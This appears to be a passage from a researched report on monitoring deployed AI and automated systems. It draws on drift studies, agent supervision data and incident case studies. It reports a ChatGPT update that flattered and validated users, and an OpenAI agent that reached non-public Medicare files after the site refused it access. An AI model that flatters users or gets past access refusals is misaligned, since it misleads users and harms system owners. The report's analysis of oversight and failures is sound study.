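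The other two studies also evaluated individual scores and obtained much higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.86. Local training may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues may also have obtained a lower AUC because they calculated it separately for each hour of the stay and then averaged the results, so the model's AUC could not benefit from sepsis being more common soon after arrival. The studies' results for the burden on staff are much more similar. In the four health systems, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

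### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

The sepsis studies measure a model's accuracy directly. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compares a classifier's accuracy with shifts in its input, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The researchers ran the classifier on the stored images to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The data covered a real event, the COVID-19 pandemic, but no doctor acted on the classifier's output.

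The main detector represented each image by 512 numbers from a neural network plus the classifier's 14 outputs. It used maximum mean discrepancy to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

In March 2020, radiologists could see that an unusual pattern in the lungs had become common and that fewer people were coming to hospital with other illnesses. The classifier's average AUC hardly changed. The drift detector flagged a change after a delay, and flagged another when the first wave of COVID-19 ended. Part of the delay arose because the detector needed enough images, which took longer to collect with fewer patients.

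Monitoring the average AUC alone would not have alerted an operator to a new disease. Monitoring the inputs alone would have, but late, and the change did no measurable harm to accuracy. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor way to detect drift, which is unsurprising, since theory already shows that drift and accuracy don't always change together. An operator would rather know whether drift gives warning of a loss of accuracy, but the pandemic data can't show this because the average accuracy never fell much.

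The stable AUC may also have hidden some harm. The researchers used software to extract the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and the software may make more mistakes when the reports describe something new. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, but the results for individual findings changed more.

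The drift detector also missed some changes in the patient population. In tests comparing two sets of 4,000 images, it detected a change when 5% of the images were replaced by images of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65, the share had to reach 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. With only 500 images, the detector never detected an increase in the share of men. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. The researchers also didn't correct for repeated testing.

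Kore and colleagues suggest measuring accuracy again after a drift alarm and checking whether the labelled sample still resembles the patients. Suppose the insurer always labels a sample in which 5% of claims are for hail. After the storm in the earlier example, hail claims make up 15% of the total and the true error rate is 3.2%, but the sample would still give an estimate of 2.4%. The insurer could find the mistake by counting all the hail claims it receives.

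### Changes over longer periods

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in different parts of a large healthcare organisation. None reliably kept the performance measured before deployment. Calibration drifted in all four, often before other changes became detectable. The AUC can fail to show this drift because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the insurer's classifier began to output a 4% chance of error wherever it used to output 2%, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but those claims would now exceed the 3.5% threshold for review.

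Calibration may not be a reliable early warning of drift everywhere. Kore and colleagues also tracked the Brier score, which penalises poorly calibrated probabilities, and found it little better than the other accuracy measures at revealing drift. They suspected that their classifier was poorly calibrated from the start. At Mass General Brigham, weekly measurements of the sepsis model showed no drift, but they covered less than six months.

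Newer monitors combine several signals. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (2026) mentions a group of monitors that together assess a detector of bleeding in the brain, and raises the question of what a hospital should do when such monitors disagree. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) finds only a few recent reports on monitoring in practice.

### People supervising AI agents

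Without setting up an experiment, software companies can record how people supervise a machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs programs for a user. By default, it asks permission before each action, so every request is a human checkpoint. Users can instead turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

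The company interprets this as a change of method as users gain experience, from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't prove that experienced users supervise as well as before. Someone who approves each action can object at every request, so they have little need to interrupt. Under automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to object, so the interruption rate could rise even if the user watches less closely. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than average from the start.

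Anthropic also found that people most often interrupted an agent to supply missing information or a correction (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

The company also analysed 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to notice. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared to make up 0.8% of the total.

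All these figures are self-reported. Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't read the underlying records to check. The company also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. Agents that take many small steps count for more in the sample, and the study covers only late 2025 and early 2026.

According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article about this research, users approve 93% of permission requests. That figure is second-hand, and even if it is exact, it doesn't measure how well users review requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user refuses 70, all of them harmful. The approval rate is 93% whether those 70 were the only harmful requests or there were 200 and the user approved the other 130.

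Planted test requests would help tell these cases apart, as planted errors would at the insurer. Records of review times and of how often users later undo actions they approved would also help. The programmer Simon Willison argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely. The approval rate is consistent with his view, but it could also mean that users read every request and find little to refuse.

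### Colonoscopy without the machine

Studies of colonoscopy provide some evidence on the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Researchers measure skill by the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

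Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

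The measure matters to patients, and the examinations were part of ordinary work. But Sánchez points out that nobody assigned doctors or periods at random. The patients, the season or some other condition at the centres may have differed between the two periods. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced the software would have shown whether detection fell there too.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

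| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The software helped inexperienced doctors while they used it, but the trial found no lasting benefit or loss.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill could disappear once the software is gone. The insurer's situation is closer to the Polish one, because its staff would decide a few claims each month without the fraud score and see it for the rest.

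The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so the trial could have missed a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. It had no comparison group either. The doctors went through the phases in a fixed order over many months, and the inexperienced ones may have improved with practice, which could hide a loss. Some of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase.

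### What observation and experiments can each show

No laboratory test of the sepsis model would have included a pandemic that emptied wards and made the remaining patients sicker within three weeks. Observing deployed systems also gives the real number of false alarms, because cases occur at their natural rate. Only records of real use can show how someone uses an agent over 750 sessions.

Observing a deployed system gives much weaker evidence about causes. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently, so that alerts would not affect the doctors, but they could not because the hospitals already relied on the alerts.

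Measuring the accuracy of alerts doesn't show whether they help patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of alert systems, not just Epic's, and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced them. An alert may save a life by making someone look at the patient again, even if the model is often wrong. But a hospital that installs alerts may also train its staff and speed up its laboratory, and before-and-after figures can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the alerts.

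Experiments with planted errors can show what a reviewer missed. Random assignment, which the Swedish mammography trial used in ordinary work, can show what caused a difference.

The insurer could do the same on a small scale. It could hide the fraud score on a random 5 of the 50 flagged claims its staff review each day, and later compare the share of errors they caught with and without the score. Those 5 claims would contain only one or two errors a day at the earlier error rate of 27% among flagged claims. Even if the insurer eventually learned the correct answer for every claim, it would need about 150 working days to distinguish reliably between a catch rate of 70% and one of 60%.

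## Incident reports

The table shows when each of five documented failures began, who noticed it and when, whether it was visible at the signal or semantic level, and what human check was in place.

| Failure | Began | Noticed | By whom | Where it was visible | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian | 18 March 2018, 5.6 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds before impact | The car's software, then the safety driver | Signal (unstable classification) and semantic (a person crossing) | A driver who could take over |
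| Zillow overpays for homes | By the third quarter of 2021 | Made public on 2 November 2021 | The company | Sale prices, which arrived months later | Managers who could stop buying |
| ChatGPT flatters its users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | OpenAI, from early use and feedback | Semantic | Expert testers and a release decision |
| Claude gives worse answers | 5, 25 and 26 August 2025 | Early August by users, late August by the company | Users | Partly signal, partly semantic | Spot checks before release |
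| OpenAI agent opens non-public Medicare files | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | Signal (refused requests) and semantic (access without permission) | Nobody intervened at the time |

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the harm happens. The fatal accident had the shortest delay, a few seconds, while the Medicare access went unnoticed for at least six weeks and apparently did little damage.

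### The safety driver in Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car acted without waiting for her approval, so she was not a human checkpoint in the strict sense and had to notice the danger herself.

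The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", each time discarding her earlier positions, and so lost track of where she was heading. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although the safety drivers met them routinely.

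The car recorded no sensor or system failure on that trip, but its data did include the changing classifications. A signal-level monitor could have counted the changes without knowing what the object was. Whether an alarm based on that count would have been useful depends on how often classifications change in ordinary traffic.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber was relying on the driver as its main protection in an emergency, but had also delayed her warning by that second. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

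The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and could probably have avoided the woman or hit her at a lower speed.

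The driver had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB cited research that found people get worse at noticing an automatic system's failures as the failures become rarer. The agency named the driver's distraction as the probable cause but also blamed Uber for doing too little about a predictable lapse of attention.

Uber had removed several other protections. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second employee, who recorded unusual events and could also have noticed a hazard or a distracted colleague. Uber cut the crew to one after a tablet made recording easier. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the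 other three, though the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

A camera also filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, mostly after somebody reported a possible violation. Uber therefore had evidence that drivers used their phones, and could have checked the recordings to find out how many. The NTSB found no sign that anybody had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerts the car and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. If the insurer's software already records whether reviewers open the policy before they approve a letter, somebody would have to read those records to find out how many reviewers skip that step.

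### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, a US property website, started a business in 2018 that bought, renovated and resold homes. In mid-October 2021 it stopped buying (Morris, 2021). The company first attributed the halt to a backlog of renovations and limited capacity (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). When it announced two weeks later that it would close the business, chief executive Rich Barton said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated" (Zillow Group, 2021).

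People who write about monitoring often describe the Zillow case as a model that drifted while nobody was watching. The company's statements support part of that account. In a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow explained that the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. It described a pandemic, a temporary freeze of the housing market and then a price rise at an unprecedented rate. A change in the price at which the same house sells is a concept shift.

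A company can monitor its forecasts closely and still find them too inaccurate. Zillow's letter mentions a "guardrail" of plus or minus 200 basis points, or 2 percentage points, for the business's unit economics, roughly the profit or loss on each home. Zillow was therefore presumably measuring the result. The limit was also tight, at about $8,000 per home, since Zillow planned to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each.

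Barton also said that expanding the business would make earnings too volatile, and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that it would have needed too much capital. These public statements fit two explanations, which call for different remedies. The forecasts may have become worse, or Zillow may have concluded that errors it could accept on a few homes were too expensive on thousands.

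Late labels would have been a problem even for a careful monitor. In the third quarter, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It lost about $304 million on the business that quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Even if every home it sold had been bought in the same quarter, 69% of the quarter's purchases would still have had no sale price at the end of it. The homes that sell first may also be the easiest to price, which would make early results look too good.

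Having a person approve each purchase would not have solved this, because the person could not have known the future price either. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have reduced the possible loss without any labels. The insurer could similarly limit how much it pays out on a new type of claim until investigators have checked the first few hundred.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

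On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had run several kinds of check before the release:

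- Tests on fixed sets of questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version.
- Experts who spent time talking to the model did not explicitly report sycophancy, but some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems. The company had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It released the update because users in the trial had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

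The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on measures such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also begun to use those ratings as an additional reward in training, which it believes helped to cause the problem. If flattery raises ratings, a more flattering model does better in the trial, so the fault looked like an improvement. The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged its decision letters by customer satisfaction alone, because customers prefer to be paid whether or not their claims are valid.

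The testers' impressions look more decisive now than they could have at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and notes that odd models are common and that relying on personal judgement feels risky. OpenAI would have to compare the impressions with those from past releases to know whether they deserved more weight. If testers also felt something was off about most updates that turned out well, their warning carried little information. OpenAI had made only five major updates to this model since May 2024, so it had few cases to compare.

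OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Three days is a quick response, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so even a short delay exposed many of them to the problem.

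OpenAI's longer account of the cause concentrates on training, but Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes an OpenAI model designer who attributed unintended effects to the instructions the update launched with. Both may have contributed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

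### Three faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

1. **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, the system sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
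2. **Corrupted output.** From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally produced words that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, or obvious errors in program code.
3. **Dropped words.** A change to how the software chooses the next word exposed an older fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip. The most probable word sometimes disappeared from the options.

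Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. On 12 September, the company reported in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

Anthropic says that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The errors may also have been too rare to change the scores noticeably. Suppose misrouting a request lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 50%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall share of correct answers falls by 0.24 percentage points. A test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so it would almost certainly miss the change.

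Individual users could see the problem much more clearly. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some users got many bad answers in a row while others saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed contradictory. A monitor that compared users or servers with each other would have been more likely to detect the problem than one that tracked an overall average.

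Two of the faults were visible at the signal level. Software can detect Thai characters in an English answer without understanding either language, and it can check whether a short request has gone to a server for long ones. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters. The dropped words were harder to find because the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules, which limit when engineers may read users' conversations, also made diagnosis harder. The company says it will now run quality tests continuously on the live system.

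Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar incident the following spring, when three changes between 4 March and 16 April made the tool worse. One was meant to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Neither staff use nor the evaluations reproduced the problems at first, though the many complaints had been about real problems, as Willison (2026) remarked that April. The company plans to have more employees use the exact version that customers get.

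The third of those changes was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic had tested it internally for weeks and found no harm. The company ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, after users had complained, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

### An OpenAI agent on a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was looking up spending on medicines as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site had denied the agent access to some of the information. OpenAI says the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records.

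Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access at the time. OpenAI discovered it in August, between six and eleven weeks after it happened, while searching old records for unintended behaviour. OpenAI was doing that search because its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

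OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event, through a public mailbox for reporting security problems. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI said it had needed the time since August to validate and investigate the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called both the delay and how OpenAI had notified the government unacceptable. He made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time.

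An operator therefore needs to measure how long it takes to discover an event and how long it then takes to tell those affected. Better monitoring shortens only the first delay. The second depends on who can authorize a notice, how certain they must be and whether they know whom to contact. An early message that said only "we may have accessed your system on 18 June" would have let the Australians check their own records while OpenAI was still investigating.

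Software can search a log for a refusal followed by access to the refused material. Deciding what that pattern means is harder, since a researcher who gets a password and tries again can produce the same one. The government also checked the agent's contacts with three other Australian sites, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the contacts appeared entirely normal. He described the impact of the Medicare incident as relatively minor.

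The government set up a taskforce to review the case and consider whether anyone had broken the law, and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals-intelligence agency. A later report, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

### The limits of case reports

Organisations have a reason to publish an account of a failure that has reached the public, but when a monitor stops a bad release, usually nobody outside hears about it. Suppose one company's testers catch 99 of 100 serious faults and another's catch 50. If each company publishes a report on one fault that got through, the two reports may look similar. The ChatGPT case also doesn't show how often a company overrules testers who are right, or holds back a good update because of a vague impression.

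The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. Without the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI might not have searched its records and found the Medicare access. ITPro reports that the company had disclosed six other cases of unintended behaviour by its agents a week before the Medicare announcement. A rise in reported incidents can mean more failures, better searching or both.

Even the length of a delay depends on where the author starts counting. In the Uber case, it is a few seconds if counted from when the sensors first detected the woman, and about five months if counted from the decision to remove the second employee. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, because investigators know which of the many odd readings came before a crash.

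The organisation responsible for a failure often writes the main account of it. OpenAI and Anthropic admitted mistakes that outsiders could hardly have discovered, such as ignoring testers' impressions. These admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing. Other statements are harder to assess. Anthropic says that it never lowers its models' quality because of high demand, but readers of its report can't verify this. Zillow gave its explanation while presenting a large loss to investors, and it had an interest in blaming an unpredictable market.

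Only the Uber case has a completed independent investigation. The NTSB still needed the company's data, but it could compare some of it with recordings from the Volvo's own systems. It could also check people's statements against records. The safety driver said her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no such activity, and the video service's records showed that her account had been streaming throughout the trip.

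## Surveys and interviews of practitioners

An accurate monitor is useless if nobody acts on its alarms. Experiments on detectors don't test whether anybody does, but researchers can at least ask the people who run the systems, through surveys and interviews.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, is one of the largest collections of expert views on monitoring. It combines 87 papers with comments from three online workshops held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff of more than ten federal agencies took part. The organisers took notes, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. At the largest workshop, which had 157 participants, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as working for organisations that deploy or distribute AI systems, though people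 could choose several roles. The comments therefore show what experts find difficult, which may differ from what operators do every day.

The report divides monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it checks | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the classifier still find fraud? |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Do the letters go out on time? |
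| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Do customers understand the letters? |
| Security | Whether the system resists attacks and misuse | Can text hidden in a claim file change the decision? |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and standards | Does a person decide the cases that the law reserves for one? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system benefits people more widely | Do wrong refusals push many families into debt? |

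Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. But the comparison is rough, because they counted every workshop comment and counted a paper only once in each category, however many relevant passages it contained.

### What operators monitor

The 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues covers 100 academic sources and 36 from outside the peer-reviewed literature. The second group includes company websites, tool manuals and white papers, but about a third of it is preprints, so "industry" describes it only approximately. The review leaves out language models and personal blogs.

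Sources in both groups most often covered monitoring of the model's performance, data drift and anomalies. Only one of the 136 sources covered monitoring of business value or how much people used the system. Privacy, trust and environmental impact appeared only in academic sources. The table gives percentages within each group.

| | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors data drift | 18% | 26% |
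| Gives declining performance as a reason to monitor | 13% | 28% |
| Gives safety violations as a reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gives a lack of labels as a reason | 3% | 8% |
| Needs no labels | 52% | 36% |
| Mentions no limitations | 32% | Nearly 70% |

Academic sources discuss safety more than industry sources do, partly because a quarter of them are about machines such as robots and self-driving cars. Industry sources report missing labels as a problem more often, yet fewer of their methods work without labels. They also seldom mention limitations, probably because many of them describe a product that a company wants to sell.

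A method's popularity is weak evidence that it works well. Among the 36 industry sources, 6 use the population stability index to detect data drift, compared with 3 of the 100 academic sources. The index raised a false alarm every day in Singh's experiment with small batches. Only 18 of the 136 sources evaluated their work in a real project or with practitioners, and 17 of those were academic.

Naveed and colleagues also cite studies in which practitioners decided what to monitor from past incidents, intuition, or trial and error. An insurer that works this way will check for amounts in pence instead of pounds after that error has cost it money, but it may have no check for a table that stops updating. Attendees at the NIST workshops named a related problem, the *streetlight effect*, in which people search where data are easy to get. For example, the insurer can easily get input distributions,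 but it would struggle to count the customers who were wrongly refused and gave up.

### What to do after an alarm

Workshop attendees said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring, and one asked whether anybody had assessed the commercial tools. The newer review by Naveed and colleagues lists products for monitoring generative AI from at least a dozen suppliers, but buyers have little independent evidence for choosing between them.

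Another attendee said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. Others wanted organisations to measure normal performance first and then set limits that trigger a review or a correction. The insurer could write such a plan for the number of claims with no recorded history, which rarely exceeds 240 a day by chance. Above that number, an engineer would check the log of failed lookups within an hour. If lookups had failed, the affected claims would wait for the repair; otherwise, staff would review a random sample of the claims with a zero. Without a plan, somebody would have to work out these steps after the alarm, while letters were still going out.

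*A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022) reports interviews with 13 practitioners from fields such as finance, healthcare and online retail. They averaged 2.7 years' experience in running models. Some built monitoring tools, and their answers partly reflected what their customers wanted. All 13 counted performance and data drift as part of monitoring, and five stressed fairness, bias and model versions.

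The researchers describe a "so what" problem, in which a monitor reports a change without helping anybody improve the business. Interviewees wanted to know which group of cases was affected and what they could do about it. They did not want the monitor to retrain the model automatically. That caution makes sense, because retraining on data from a broken join would build the fault into the model.

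### Alarm fatigue

One interviewee imagined a drift alarm waking them at midnight and said, "if there is no drift, I am going to be mad". Another said an ideal system should not create alert fatigue. A third described an app that people used more at weekends, and asked how a monitor could tell this pattern from a real anomaly. An operator can compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays, but recognising yearly patterns, such as winter accidents, takes several years of data.

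In her talk *Symptom-based alerting for machine learning*, Weichbrodt (2023), a consultant who has run more than 30 models in production, quotes a data scientist at a lending company that had introduced a monitoring tool. The tool raised several alarms a week about changes in the inputs, and the team acted on none of them. Most of the changes came from business decisions elsewhere in the company or had no known explanation.

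This is one second-hand anecdote. It shows how a team can run a monitor and get no benefit from it, but it doesn't show that the alarms were false. Some of the unexplained changes may have been faults that nobody investigated.

These sources contain little direct evidence of alarm fatigue among engineers. Only one of the 136 sources in the 2025 review listed preventing it as a goal. The NIST report uses the term once, for users who ignore requests for feedback. Even so, the high false-alarm rates measured in experiments make fatigue likely, and nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts until the hospital paused the alerts.

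One of Shergadwala and colleagues' interviewees doubted that the right measures of fatigue exist. An operator could start with its own records of how long people take to open each alarm and how many alarms they close without looking at the data. Longer delays may only mean that the team is busy, so planting a fault would be a better test. The insurer could give the monitor a copy of yesterday's claims with 300 histories blanked, without changing the live system, and see whether anybody investigates.

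### Who owns an alarm

At the NIST workshops, people asked who should monitor a system, who should repair it after an incident, and who could act on the monitoring results. Weichbrodt advises companies to decide who is responsible for the alarms before they buy a tool, and to check whether that person can trace a fault through the inputs, the model and the outputs.

Suppose the insurer's average fraud score drops because the table of earlier claims has stopped updating. The alarm goes to the data scientists, who own the classifier but can't repair the table. The database team could repair it, but its monitors show a healthy server. The claims department, which is responsible for the decisions, receives no alarm. Each team could reasonably assume that the problem is another team's. One named person should therefore be responsible for the alarm until it is resolved, even if somebody else does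 the repair.

Shergadwala and colleagues' interviewees wanted an organisation to oversee its models centrally instead of relying on the person or team that built them. Central oversight is harder when the cause of a problem lies outside the organisation. In one of Weichbrodt's cases, a client changed a product without telling her team, and people who weren't logged in began to use it. Workshop attendees said they knew little about what outside suppliers' applications do with their data.

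### Alerting on harm

Weichbrodt argues that most machine-learning monitoring starts at the wrong end. Her advice adapts a rule from ordinary software, which is to raise alarms about symptoms that users feel and to use other measurements to find the cause. She ranks the things to monitor as follows:

1. **Errors and feared outcomes.** If the right answers arrive quickly, measure the model's errors directly. A food-delivery company knows the true delivery time after about an hour. Also ask the people responsible for the service what they fear most, and turn those fears into measurements.
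2. **Final outputs.** Track what the service returns after all business rules, including the share of empty answers.
3. **Inputs.** Use changes in the inputs mainly to diagnose an alarm from the first two groups.

She makes an exception for differences between the training data and the data the live model receives, which she puts in the first group.

Experiments partly support this order. In Rabanser and colleagues' comparison, testing the classifier's outputs worked best. But the drift detector for chest X-rays flagged a new disease that a hospital would want to know about, even though it had hardly affected average accuracy.

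Harm is also harder to measure than the ranking suggests. One of Weichbrodt's examples is a lender that worries about rejecting people unfairly, so it raises an alarm when its model's precision falls below 95%. Precision here would be the share of rejected applicants who were bad risks. The lender seldom finds out which ones were, because it never gave them a loan. Weichbrodt points out the same problem for people rejected as likely fraudsters. To measure precision, the lender would need to recheck a random sample of rejections.

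Monitoring outputs is an imperfect substitute, since it would not reveal the gang with the forged invoices. An alarm about harm comes too late if the decision that caused the harm cannot be undone.

Checking the inputs would have been the easiest way to catch some of the silent failures in Weichbrodt's career. In one, a fraud model began to receive times in milliseconds instead of seconds, and a range check would have flagged the first such case. The insurer could therefore raise an alarm immediately for an impossible value, but only show a changed distribution on a dashboard unless there are also signs of harm.

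### Teams that run language models and agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports 20 interview-based case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners with deployed systems, covering 26 fields. 68% of the agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. Most teams prompted existing models without further training. They named reliability as their biggest difficulty.

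A short run limits how far an error can spread. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step run succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step run about 60%. A short run also gives the reviewer less to read. But the survey figures are uncertain, because even with a random sample of 86 people, a result of 68% could be off by about 10 points in either direction. A study of deployed agents would also miss teams that withdrew theirs after they failed.

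Attendees at the NIST workshops worried that human review would not keep up as the number of users grew, and asked how to combine it with LLM judges. They also mentioned the cost of human review. Feedback from users is cheaper, but one attendee expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. User feedback can reveal a new kind of complaint, as it did with Claude's faulty servers, but the share of complaints in it is a poor estimate of the share of bad answers.

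### Where accounts and measurements differ

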